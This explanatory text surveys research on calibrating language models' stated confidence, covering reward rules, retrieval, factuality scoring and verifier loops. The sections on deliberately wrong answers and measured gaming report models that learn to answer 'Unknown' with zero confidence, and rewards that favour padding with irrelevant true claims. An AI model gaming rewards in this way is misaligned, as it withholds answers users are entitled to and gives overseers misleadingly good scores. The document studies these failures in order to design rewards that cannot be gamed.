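The approach that takes the least computation keeps the model unchanged and corrects its probabilities afterwards. *Temperature scaling* divides every token's score by a constant, T, before converting the scores to probabilities. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest logarithmic penalty on questions with known answers. If a model gives 98% to one of two options, the odds are 49 to 1. Setting T to 2 changes the odds to √49 to 1, or 7 to 1, which lowers the confidence to 87.5%. The same T lowers 90% to 75%.

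According to *Generalized Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks* (2023), this simple method calibrates better than several more sophisticated ones but cannot improve how a model ranks its answers by confidence. In the example, the first answer still ranks above the second, even if only the second is right.

A *correctness classifier* can change the ranking. This second model reads a question and an answer and predicts whether the answer is right. It learns from answers that a checker has marked. A classifier as large as the original model takes a lot of computing power to train and run, so some developers use a *linear probe* instead, which predicts correctness from a weighted sum of the numbers inside the original model.

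### A reward for correctness and calibration

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a single model to do both jobs. They call the method *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards*, or RLCR. The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, writes an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and states a confidence, c, between 0 and 1. Its reward is

correctness − (c − correctness)²

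where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 |
| 99% | 0.9999 | −0.98 |

Let p be the chance that the answer is right. The expected reward then simplifies to

p² − (p − c)²

The second term is zero when c = p, so the model's expected score is highest when it states its true chance of being right. That leaves p², which grows with p, so the model also scores best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.36 if it states 60% and 0.21 if it states 99%.

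RLCR can also provide a training signal where ordinary right/wrong rewards provide none. Suppose all eight sampled answers to a question are wrong, but seven come with 95% confidence and one with 60%. RLCR gives the seven a reward of −0.90 and the eighth −0.36, so training makes the lower confidence more likely. If all eight state 95%, their rewards are equal and RLCR provides no signal either. Damani and colleagues also removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation because they thought doing so might help on questions where confidence was extremely far off.

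### Results on HotpotQA

HotpotQA is a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, on 20,000 of them. Each question came with eight paragraphs. These included both relevant paragraphs for a third of the questions, one for another third and neither for the rest, so the model often had to answer without enough evidence. The test questions included both relevant paragraphs.

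| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Right answer ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 53 points | 0.53 | 54% |
| RL for correctness only | 63.0% | 37 | 0.37 | 50% |
| The same, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 7 | 0.22 | 66% |
| The same, with a linear probe | 63.0% | 10 | 0.24 | 55% |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 0.21 | 69% |

The last column shows how often the right answer had the higher stated confidence in random pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The model trained with RL for correctness scored 50%, the same as chance, and stated 90–100% confidence for nearly every answer. The model trained with RLCR used the whole confidence range and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy.

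Most of the improvement in the Brier score came from lower confidence overall. A model that got 62.1% of the questions right and stated 62% confidence every time would score about 0.24, compared with 0.37 for the overconfident model and 0.21 for RLCR. The remaining improvement, from 0.24 to 0.21, reflects some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The written analysis of possible mistakes reduced calibration error less than the reward did. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained only for correctness to write such an analysis, its calibration error fell from 37 points to 34. The RLCR model's calibration error rose from 3 points to 9 when they told it to skip the analysis, which was still far below 37, and its responses were less than half as long.

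On mathematics problems, RLCR cut calibration error from 26 points to 10 with almost no change in accuracy. A separate classifier also reached 10 points, and it ranked the right answer higher 78% of the time, compared with 67% for RLCR. The results varied with the starting model. Compared with correctness rewards, RLCR lowered calibration error on HotpotQA from 38 points to 9 for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model, but only from 36 to 23 for Qwen3-8B.

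### When a deliberately wrong answer pays

Without the correctness term, RLCR would reward a model more for a deliberately wrong answer than for a sincere attempt it was unsure of. Under the Brier score alone, a model that is 60% sure and says so has an expected reward of −0.24. If it instead gives an answer that is certain to be wrong and states zero confidence, its reward is 0 because its forecast is perfect. The correctness term raises the expected reward for the sincere attempt to 0.36 and leaves the reward for the deliberate error at 0.

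The size and type of the calibration penalty also matter. The table shows the expected reward for a model that gives its best answer and states its true chance of being right. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets a reward of 0 under every rule, so it scores better than the best answer wherever the table shows a negative number.

| Reward | 40% chance of being right | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
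| Brier score alone | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.16 |
| Logarithmic score alone | −0.67 | −0.67 | −0.50 |
| Correctness with logarithmic score | −0.27 | −0.07 | 0.30 |
| Correctness with doubled Brier score | −0.08 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Correctness with Brier score (RLCR) | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

A model can sometimes get more reward by giving up on a question than by trying to answer it, which Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call *confidence reward hacking* in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. This happens when the model's chance of being right is below about 65% with the logarithmic score, or below 50% with the doubled Brier score.

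### Rewards that cannot be gamed

Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards avoid the problem. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. They prove that a model can never gain by giving up or by misstating its confidence if three conditions hold:

1. At every confidence, c × (slope of f) + (1 − c) × (slope of g) = 0.
2. As c rises, f never falls and g never rises.
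3. As c approaches zero, f is at least as high as g.

Under the first two conditions, a model does best by stating its true chance of being right. If it already states that number, raising it slightly gains as much on the right answers as it loses on the wrong ones.

The third condition removes the incentive to give up. As a model's chance of being right rises, its expected reward for stating that chance changes at the rate f(c) − g(c). By the second condition, this difference is smallest at zero confidence, so if it isn't negative there, a better answer never lowers the expected reward.

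RLCR only just passes, since f and g are both 0 at zero confidence. Doubling the Brier score makes the reward fail, because f is then −1 at zero confidence while g is still 0. The logarithmic score fails with any finite bonus for correctness, because f falls without limit as confidence approaches zero. Damani and colleagues had proved this for constant bonuses, and Tan and colleagues extended the result to bonuses that vary with confidence.

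The same theory connects stated confidence to the abstention thresholds of Kalai and colleagues. Imagine giving the model's answer to many quizzes at once. Each has its own threshold, t, and awards 1 for a right answer, −t/(1 − t) for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A stated confidence of 70% then works as an instruction to answer in every quiz with a threshold below 70% and abstain in the rest. If quizzes with threshold t have weight w(t), the total rewards are

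f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt

g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t) × t/(1 − t) dt

Tan and colleagues prove that every reward that meets their conditions can be built this way, apart from constants added to f and g. A weight of 2(1 − t), which counts lenient quizzes more than strict ones, gives f = 1 − (1 − c)² and g = −c², the reward used in RLCR. Training for calibrated confidence is therefore equivalent to training for sensible abstention at every threshold at once. Wu and colleagues had tried to teach such abstention by drawing a random threshold for each problem, which gave the model feedback on only one threshold at a time.

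If all the quizzes count equally, the reward is c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. A wrong answer gets −0.3 at 60% confidence, −3.6 at 99% and −8.2 at 99.99%. The penalty grows without limit, as it does for a Kelly bettor, but the model still gains nothing by giving up. The logarithmic score encourages giving up because it also penalizes right answers without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero.

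Developers can also choose a reward that penalises overstatement more than understatement. Under the equal-weight reward, a model with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.08 on average by stating 80% confidence and 0.04 by stating 40%. Under RLCR, it loses 0.04 either way. Tan and colleagues trained small models with a range of such rewards and found that the average gap between confidence and accuracy mostly shifted in the direction they predicted.

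### Measured cases of gaming

Tan and colleagues also tested whether models really learn to give up. The table shows Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy on HotpotQA questions with some paragraphs removed, and on the easiest group of problems from DeepMath, a mathematics dataset, after training with different rewards.

| Reward | Does giving up ever pay? | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
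|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | No | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Correctness with Brier score | No | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Equal-weight reward | No | 61.1% | 40.0% | 19.2% | 33.1% |
| Correctness with doubled Brier score | Yes | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness with logarithmic score | Yes | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier score alone | Yes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

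With the doubled Brier score, accuracy fell by about a sixth on the easy HotpotQA questions and by more than half on the hard ones. This fits the theory, in which giving up raises the expected reward only when the chance of being right is below 50%. Some responses were just "Unknown" with zero confidence. Tan and colleagues warn that developers could miss this, because overall accuracy may keep rising while the model gives up on harder questions.

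Models don't always game a reward that can be gamed. On HotpotQA questions with all the paragraphs present, training with either the doubled Brier score or the logarithmic score gave accuracy within about a point of that from training for correctness alone. Damani and colleagues also found that accuracy didn't collapse when they used the logarithmic score on HotpotQA. It was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR.

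In a simpler task designed to be uncertain, the model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next draw, or could give an invalid answer with zero confidence. Under RLCR, it predicted correctly 34% of the time. With the logarithmic score, it gave the invalid answer nearly every time, so its accuracy and calibration error were both zero and its Brier score was perfect. A calibration result therefore means little without the accuracy figure.

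Whether "Unknown, 0%" counts as gaming depends on what the developer wanted. The doubled Brier score sets the same 50% cut-off as a one-point penalty for wrong answers, which is meant to make the model say "I don't know" below that cut-off. But the model also gave up on all the easy DeepMath problems, more than half of which it could solve after training for correctness. This resembles the excessive abstention that a fixed penalty can cause.

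The equal-weight reward's 33% on DeepMath is harder to explain, because giving up never increases the expected reward under that rule. The conditions determine which behaviour has the highest expected reward, but not whether training will produce it.

Tan and colleagues also kept the logarithmic score by reducing its weight to about a fifth of the correctness reward. At that weight, giving up can raise the model's expected reward only when its chance of being right is below about 1.3%, and developers can remove that incentive by setting a minimum stated confidence of about 0.5%. Accuracy then stayed close to that of training for correctness alone.

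### Training the confidence but not the answer

Another way to prevent gaming is to stop the calibration reward from changing the answers. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, had Llama 3 8B answer trivia questions and then state a confidence from 0 to 10. They used the logarithmic score as the reward but trained only the confidence, treating the answer as fixed. They describe this as a betting game, with higher confidence as a larger bet. To keep the penalty finite, they kept the confidence used in the score slightly above 0 and slightly below 1.

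The trained models were much better calibrated, even on kinds of questions they had not trained on. Before training, the model's calibration error on the trivia questions was 35 points. PPO-M and PPO-C, the repairs by Leng and colleagues, barely changed this, with errors of 33 and 36 points. Sampling several answers and measuring how often they agreed reduced the error to 11 points, but it multiplies the computation needed for every question.

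Damani and colleagues tried a similar arrangement with the Brier score, starting from the model they had already trained for correctness. When the reward applied to the whole response, accuracy fell to zero. When it applied only to the analysis and the confidence, accuracy stayed at 62% and calibration error was 8 points. But the model gave right answers higher confidence than wrong ones only 53% of the time, compared with 69% for RLCR. Damani and colleagues suggest that the earlier training may have made the model a poor starting point, or that learning to answer and learning to judge the answer help each other.

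*Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of confidence to guide testing and diagnosis in a simulated hospital. One agent reads the patient's records, proposes a diagnosis and states its confidence. A second agent considers both and either orders another test or commits to a diagnosis. The two agents share weights, which are trained in turn on the diagnosis, the confidence and the choice of tests. On real records of patients with one of four abdominal diseases, the training improved diagnoses and reduced the cost of testing.

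### Long answers and several answers

One number is not much help for a biography in which nine sentences are true and the tenth is invented. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, trained models to put a confidence from 0 to 10 after every sentence. A fact-checking model with access to evidence gave each sentence a factuality score, F, also from 0 to 10. With both numbers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the reward for each sentence depends on

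F ln c + (1 − F) ln(1 − c)

This is the logarithmic score extended to partly true sentences, and it is highest when c = F. In a second version, the model learned from pairs of identical texts, one with the fact-checker's scores attached and the other with random scores. Zhang and colleagues report better calibration than earlier methods on three datasets, using about a twentieth of the computing time of methods that sample many answers.

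The confidence reward doesn't penalise false sentences that are given low confidence. On its own, it would favour sentences that are obviously true or obviously false, since those are the easiest to score. Zhang and colleagues therefore added smaller rewards for informative content and correct formatting. The fact-checker's mistakes also affect what the model learns. If the checker regularly marks a certain kind of true sentence as false, the model learns to give such sentences low confidence.

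Some questions call for several possible answers. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give three different answers, each with its own confidence. The reward was the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the three confidences. The table shows the calibration error of the top answer, in percentage points.

| Training | Medical diagnosis | HotpotQA with missing evidence | Programming |
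|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, correctness only | 34 | 48 | 56 |
| One answer, RLCR | 2 | 13 | 53 |
| Three answers, correctness only | 16 | 38 | 54 |
| Three answers, RLCR | 1 | 31 | 37 |

On HotpotQA, giving three answers made RLCR's calibration worse. The model's three confidences tended to add up to 100%, although the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. The rules allowed lower totals and the reward favoured them, but the model rarely produced them, so training had little to reinforce. Giving three answers also reduced accuracy in diagnosis, where the top answer was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for single-answer RLCR.

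### Warming up with random noise

Another proposal is to train a network on noise before it sees any real data. Cheon and Paik (2024), in *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, found that networks with random starting weights already give some answers high confidence. To lower this confidence, they first trained image classifiers on random inputs with random labels. Since nothing in the noise predicts the label, the loss is lowest when the network gives every label the same probability, so with ten labels its confidence approaches 10%. Training on real images then starts from this low confidence.

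The experiments used six-layer networks and 4,000 small photographs. Without the warm-up, the trained networks were clearly overconfident. With it, they were more accurate, and their average confidence no longer differed significantly from their accuracy. The warm-up helped most in deep networks with little training data, and it also lowered confidence on unfamiliar kinds of images.

Cheon and Paik (2026) published the journal version, *Brain-inspired warm-up training with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in April. KAIST's *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure”* suggests that the method could apply to generative AI and to the starting weights of nearly all deep-learning models. There is reason to doubt how much it would help language models. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models are usually well calibrated when they answer directly, and much of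 the overconfidence appears in later training. The effect of a warm-up before pretraining would have to last through all the stages that follow.

### New subjects and users' decisions

Damani and colleagues tested the models they had trained on HotpotQA on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. These are the averages:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Right answer ranked higher |
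|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 53.3% | 40 points | 54% |
| RL for correctness only | 53.9% | 46 | 50% |
| The same, with a separate classifier | 53.9% | 24 | 58% |
| RLCR | 56.2% | 21 | 68% |

Training for correctness alone left the model worse calibrated on new subjects than the base model. RLCR cut that calibration error roughly in half, to 21 points, but this was still seven times its error on HotpotQA. The RLCR-trained model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers to the same question also often added up to more than 100%.

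Results on a single dataset can mislead. The model trained only for correctness stated 85–100% confidence on every dataset, and it looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA because every method got about 90% of those questions right.

An overstated confidence estimate can be worse for users than no estimate. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* points out that someone who reads "95 percent sure" has no reason to seek a second opinion, even if the model is right only half the time. Shryock (2026), in *AI's new prescription*, describes an MIT proposal for medical AI to flag predictions whose stated certainty exceeds what the evidence supports, and then suggest a specific test or a specialist.

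Reliable confidence estimates would let each user set their own threshold for accepting answers, so developers would not have to choose one penalty for wrong answers for everyone. But if only 60% of the answers marked 80% are right, those estimates will mislead a user who needs at least a 75% chance of being right.

RLCR's ranking of answers by confidence worsened much less on new subjects than its calibration did. Right answers had higher confidence than wrong ones 69% of the time on HotpotQA and 68% on the other datasets. A hospital or a law firm could therefore check a sample of answers in its own field and rescale the stated confidences to match the measured accuracy, much as temperature scaling does. Rescaling would not improve the ranking, however, so many wrong answers would still have higher confidence than right ones.

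## Retrieval as a source of correction

Better confidence estimates help users decide which answers to check, but they don't correct wrong answers. Retrieved documents can supply the correct information. If a search program finds a page with Kalai's birthday and adds the page to the prompt, the model can copy the date without any change to its weights. Developers can also retrieve documents during training and use them to grade the model's answers. Training on those grades changes the weights, so the model may invent fewer birthdays even when the prompt doesn't include a page with the date.

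### From a search query to a cited answer

In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a program fetches documents for a model to use in its answer. The process usually has five steps, and a confident error can get through at any of them.

| Step | How a confident error can survive or arise |
|---|---|
| Query | The model is sure of a wrong answer and doesn't search, or it searches for the wrong person |
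| Fetch | The search misses the right page or returns a false one |
| Read | The model overlooks the relevant sentence or applies it to someone else |
| Answer | The model keeps its original belief, or sounds surer than the passage justifies |
| Cite | The citation leads to a real page that doesn't support the claim, so the error looks checked |

*BalanceRAG* (2026) found that a model scored about the same on many questions with or without retrieved documents, but answered others correctly only with them. Searching every time therefore wastes computation, but a program that searches only when the model seems unsure will miss the model's confident errors.

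The benefit also depends on the subject. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) scored long answers on a 100-point scale that combines accuracy with the number of correct facts. Retrieved documents raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 40 to 84 on biographies, but only from 71 to 73 on FAVA, a more general set of factual questions.

### What poor passages do to confidence

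Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, gave four small open models three Wikipedia passages per question and asked for an answer and a confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) averaged between 41 and 58 points, depending on the model and the search method. That alone doesn't show that the passages caused the miscalibration, since small models are often overconfident without them.

They therefore ran controlled tests on two of the models. Each model was given either a correct passage alone or the same passage with two unhelpful ones written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last two columns show how much the extra passages reduced the models' ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

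| Added passages | Average confidence | Fall in ranking, Llama 3.1 8B | Fall in ranking, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant to the question | Rose | 8.6% | 15.7% |
| On the topic, but without the answer | Rose | 4.6% | 10.7% |
| Supporting a wrong answer | About the same | 9.1% | 16.1% |

Contradictory passages did the most damage. They also increased ECE by 32% for Llama and 35% for the DeepSeek model, although the paper doesn't specify whether these are relative changes or percentage points. The false passages outnumbered the true one two to one, so some wrong answers are understandable, but the models were about as confident as when they had seen no conflict. Irrelevant passages made the models more confident even though they contained no evidence either way.

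Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, measured confidence by how often 16 sampled answers agreed. These are the Brier scores, where lower is better:

| Documents in the prompt | Llama, English questions | Qwen, Chinese questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.250 |
| 10 unhelpful | 0.192 | 0.261 |
| 1 useful, 9 unhelpful | 0.026 | 0.078 |
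| 1 useful, 19 unhelpful | 0.028 | 0.075 |

One useful document greatly improved the score, even among 19 unhelpful ones. This is compatible with the NOVA results because the two studies used different baselines. A cluttered set of documents that includes the answer can be much better than no documents and still worse than the answer alone. Zhou, Huang and colleagues also chose unhelpful documents that were similar to the question, rather than ones that contradicted the answer.

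The results also depend on how confidence is measured. When Llama stated its confidence as a number, its Brier score improved from 0.445 to 0.139 with ten unhelpful documents. These scores leave out questions the model refused to answer, and unhelpful documents made refusals much more common. Without documents, Qwen2.5-7B refused 3% of all questions and none of those it usually got right. With ten unhelpful documents, both rates rose to 36%, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer fell from 41% to 17%.

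### Training a model to read cautiously

Liu and colleagues wrote three rules for handling passages. A model should ignore irrelevant ones, and it should rely on its own knowledge if none of the passages helps or if they contradict one another. They fine-tuned each model on about 2,000 of its own responses, in which it judged every passage before answering. Averaged over the four models, calibration error in their tests with constructed passages changed as follows:

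| Method | ECE |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 41 points |
| Rules in the prompt, no training | 35 |
| Training on answers and confidence only | 41 |
| Training that included the passage judgements | 30 |

Learning to judge the passages seems to have mattered more than learning which confidence to state. But if the model's own belief is wrong, and one passage corrects it while another doesn't, the rule for contradictions makes the model discard the correction. At best, the model then repeats its error with less confidence.

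Training a model to refuse can also make it fail to use good evidence. Zhou, Huang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B unhelpful documents during training and taught it to answer what it knew and refuse the rest. With ten unhelpful documents, the share of questions it answered correctly or rightly refused rose from 29% to 62%. With one useful document among the ten, that share fell from 86% to 79%, and the model refused 23% of the questions even though the answer was in the prompt.

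Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, used RL to train models to answer from five Wikipedia passages. A program marked the answers against known ones, so the passages were only reading material and played no part in the grading. Confidence, c, was the average probability of the answer's tokens, and before training it was above 0.8 for many wrong answers. The reward was

- 1 − 0.5(1 − c)² for a right answer
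- −1 − 0.5c² for a wrong answer
- q − 0.5 for abstaining

A wrong answer gets −1.18 at 60% confidence and −1.49 at 99%. The reward for abstaining depends on q, the estimated probability that the model would get this question right less than half the time, based on its other sampled answers. If one of those answers was right and five were wrong, q is about 0.94 and abstaining gets 0.44, but if five were right and one was wrong, abstaining gets −0.44. A fixed reward for "I don't know" would be the same in both cases.

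The published scores imply these results for Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, but told to abstain if unsure | 27% | 37% | 36% |
| RL, 1 for right and 0 otherwise | 49% | 50% | 0% |
| RL, 1 for right, 0 for abstaining, −1 for wrong | 34% | 19% | 47% |
| CalibraRL | 27% | 12% | 61% |

CalibraRL made the fewest errors, but it also withheld many answers it could have got right. Its right answers minus its wrong ones came to 14 points, the same as with the simpler −1 penalty. The benefit was clearer with Qwen2.5-7B, where this difference averaged 21 points over three datasets, compared with 15 for the simpler penalty. Llama's calibration error fell from 32 points to 19 on Natural Questions, but it was still 35 on HotpotQA after training. Removing the confidence penalty lowered average precision by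 only about one point, so much of the improvement had other causes.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

A biography has no single reference answer to compare it with. Automatic scorers such as FActScore and VeriScore therefore use a model to split the text into claims, search for evidence on each one, and judge whether the evidence supports it. The basic score is the share of supported claims. *EAVer* (2026) trains one model to group the claims, search for evidence, reuse it, and judge them. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) checks each sentence of a model's reasoning against evidence and adds the average result to the reward for a correct final answer.

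Rewarding a model for the share of its claims that are supported favours short answers. Suppose a model is 95% sure of one fact about a person and 70% sure of nine others. An answer with only the first fact has an expected score of 0.95, compared with 0.725 for an answer with all ten.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, using a reward model that scored only the truthfulness of claims. On LongWiki, a set of questions that need long answers, it raised the share of supported claims from 44% to 72%. Recall, which compares the number of correct facts with a target of 32, fell from 66% to 37%.

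A model can also fill its answer with true claims that nobody asked for. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, asked a model in training who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, added that few details were available, and went on to list many correct facts about immigration law. Their proposed reward is

F/(T + 1) + λ ln(1 + F) + μJ

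where F is the number of supported claims and T is the total. J is 1 if a judging model prefers the answer to the starting model's and 0 otherwise, and λ and μ set the weights. The second term rewards detail and the third discourages irrelevance. Across six test sets, they report that the share of false claims fell by 23 percentage points on average while the number of correct facts rose by 23%.

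In a later replication, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) used this method and four others to train the same Llama 3.1 8B model. None substantially improved on the untrained model. In biographies, 34% of claims had support after training with the reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, compared with 35% before. The replication used only about a tenth of the original training, so the full method may work better. But the replication also found that this reward still rose as answers included more true but irrelevant claims.

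Searching for every claim is slow. Li and colleagues counted about 52 searches per answer for FActScore. They instead prepared a checklist for each question in advance, listing facts that the model had already produced and that Wikipedia supported. During RL, they rewarded answers for covering the checklist and for scoring well with the truthfulness model, which needed no searches. After training, 55% of claims on LongWiki were supported, and recall was 68%, slightly higher than before. Because the checklist includes only facts the model has produced, the model can't learn other facts from it.

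### A reward for having no contradictions

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, replaced a reward based on the share of supported claims with a *binary retrieval-augmented reward*. They collected up to ten web pages in advance for each training prompt. When the model answers, a program picks the most relevant passages from those pages, and another model, Qwen3-32B, compares them with the whole answer. The reward is 0 if Qwen3-32B finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise.

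On its own, this rule favours short answers even more strongly. In the earlier example, the answer with one fact has a 95% chance of being free of errors, while the answer with all ten has a 4% chance if the errors are independent. "I don't know" also gets a reward of 1 because it contradicts nothing, so a model can never increase its expected reward by answering instead of abstaining.

A penalty for moving away from the starting model keeps the trained model answering. Under Shapira and colleagues' formula for the ideal trade-off between reward and penalty, every answer with a reward of 1 becomes more likely by the same factor. If a detailed correct answer was more likely than a vague one before training, it will still be more likely afterward. A reward based on the share of supported claims gives these answers different scores and can reverse which is more likely. In one experiment, a penalty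 weight of 0.001 was too weak and led to short, uninformative answers, while 0.003 prevented this.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. The chat score comes from AlpacaEval, where a model judges the quality of replies, and the last column averages ten tests of chat, knowledge, reasoning and coding.

| Training | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | Chat score | Other skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
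| None | 62% | 61% | 55 | 62 |
| Preference pairs ranked by supported claims | 53% | 57% | 53 | 61 |
| RL, general quality | 65% | 58% | 55 | 61 |
| RL, share of supported claims | 41% | 42% | 42 | 60 |
| RL, binary reward | 38% | 28% | 54 | 62 |

The binary reward reduced errors the most and barely changed the chat score. Rewarding the share of supported claims instead lowered that score by 12 points. With the binary reward, the average number of claims in a biography fell from 30 to 14, but the number of correct claims stayed at about nine. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, wrong answers fell from 71% to 27% and right answers from about 20% to 18%, while the model abstained on 55%. Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped training if any skill score fell by more than 10%, so the skills tests were not a fully independent check.

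When the prompt required an answer to every PopQA question, accuracy was 20.2% before training and 20.6% after. The model had therefore learned to withhold wrong answers but had learned almost no new facts. Documents in the prompt do provide new facts, which is how they could double Qwen3-8B's score on biographies.

Luo and colleagues tested the binary reward again, using their combined score for accuracy and detail. Averaged over five test sets, the score rose only from 65.6 to 65.8 for Qwen3-8B, but from 61.5 to 68.1 for Llama 3.1 8B. Removing false facts counts for less in a score that also counts correct ones, but that doesn't explain why the two models differed so much.

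### Marking doubt before writing the answer

Luo and colleagues also proposed a method that lets a model consider doubtful claims while it reasons but leave them out of its answer. They first had models reason about questions and used web searches to label each reasoning step "reliable" or "unreliable". GPT-5 then rewrote each answer to remove or soften whatever depended on unreliable steps. They fine-tuned the models on the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answers. The fine-tuned models label their own steps without searching the web.

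This raised Qwen3-8B's combined score from 65.6 to 69.1, and further training with guidance from a larger model raised it to 70.6. Its answers became 63% shorter, so most of the claims it left out evidently added little to the score. In another test, the researchers found that the labels affect what the model writes: switching some from unreliable to reliable made the answers longer, and switching them the other way made the answers shorter.

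The fine-tuned models also did better when they were given documents. Qwen3-8B's score on biographies with documents rose from 84 to 88. However, in a sample of 1,000, rewriting raised the share of supported claims in the training answers from 68% to 80%, so about a fifth were still unsupported.

### False, missing and misread sources

If the fetched pages repeat a common mistake, the binary reward penalises the correct answer for contradicting them. Retrieval during training can teach the model a false belief as effectively as a true one, whereas a false page fetched at answer time affects only the answers that use it.

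When no source covers a claim, the result depends on the grading rule. A scorer that requires support marks a true but obscure claim as wrong, while one that checks only for contradictions accepts an invented detail about an obscure person. Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies against Wikipedia articles instead of web searches, and the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points for the models that gave long answers. The Wikipedia passages supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web searches had supported. The choice of evidence changed the scores more than the choice of training method.

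Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Where their labels agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A model trained on its verdicts could learn to leave out some true facts because the scorer wrongly rejects them.

*Double-Calibration* (2026) proposes separate confidence estimates for the retrieved evidence and the final answer, so that a model can show when its evidence is weak. This approach is less likely to help when a false page looks trustworthy. Finding the right page also doesn't guarantee that a model or a grader will read it correctly. Even people disagree about what a source supports, and two researchers gave the same verdict on only 78% of the claims they judged.

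## Verification by tests, proof checkers and the model itself

Developers can check some answers without any documents, by running a program to see whether it works or by having a computer check a mathematical proof step by step. A *verifier* is anything that checks whether an answer is right. The more a verifier has in common with the model it checks, such as training text or weights, the more of the model's mistakes it is likely to accept.

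### The generate-check-revise loop

Most systems that use a verifier while answering follow the same steps:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. The verifier passes or fails it, often with a message such as the output of a failed test.
3. If the draft fails, a program adds the draft and the message to the prompt.
4. The model writes a new draft, which goes back to step 2.
5. The loop ends when a draft passes or the attempts run out. In the second case the safest output is no answer.

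Suppose a user wants a function that finds the median of a list, and the model's first draft sorts the list and returns the middle item. A test on the list 1, 2, 3, 4 fails because the function returns 3 instead of 2.5. If the failure message is added to the prompt, the model will probably add a rule for lists of even length. If all the tests had used lists of odd length, the faulty draft would have passed, and the user would have had more reason to trust it than before testing.

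How far a pass can be trusted depends on the model as well as the verifier. Take a checker that passes every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, and give it 1,000 answers:

| Model's accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 25 | 4.8% |
| 10% | 100 | 45 | 31% |

The less accurate model gives nine wrong answers for every right one, so a checker that passes even a small fraction of the wrong answers lets through many errors. To bring the 31% down to 5%, the checker could pass at most about 0.6% of wrong answers.

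A second checker that also passes 5% of wrong answers might help. If its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, only 2.2% of the answers that pass both are wrong. If it passes exactly the same wrong answers, the figure stays at 31%.

A wrong answer is more likely to pass a checker when the model can retry. If the model always gets a question wrong and each draft has an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one of 20 drafts will pass 64% of the time. Allowing many attempts therefore requires a stricter checker than allowing only one.

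### What Lean checked, and what it could not

Proof checkers come closest to accepting no errors. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. A small program inside it, the *kernel*, checks that every step follows from fixed logical rules, regardless of how persuasive the wording is.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, and it runs to 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) The certificate rests on four findings:

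1. The formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib is correct. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. Alpöge's files compile without errors, as dozens of people reported.
3. The theorem they prove is exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accept the proof.

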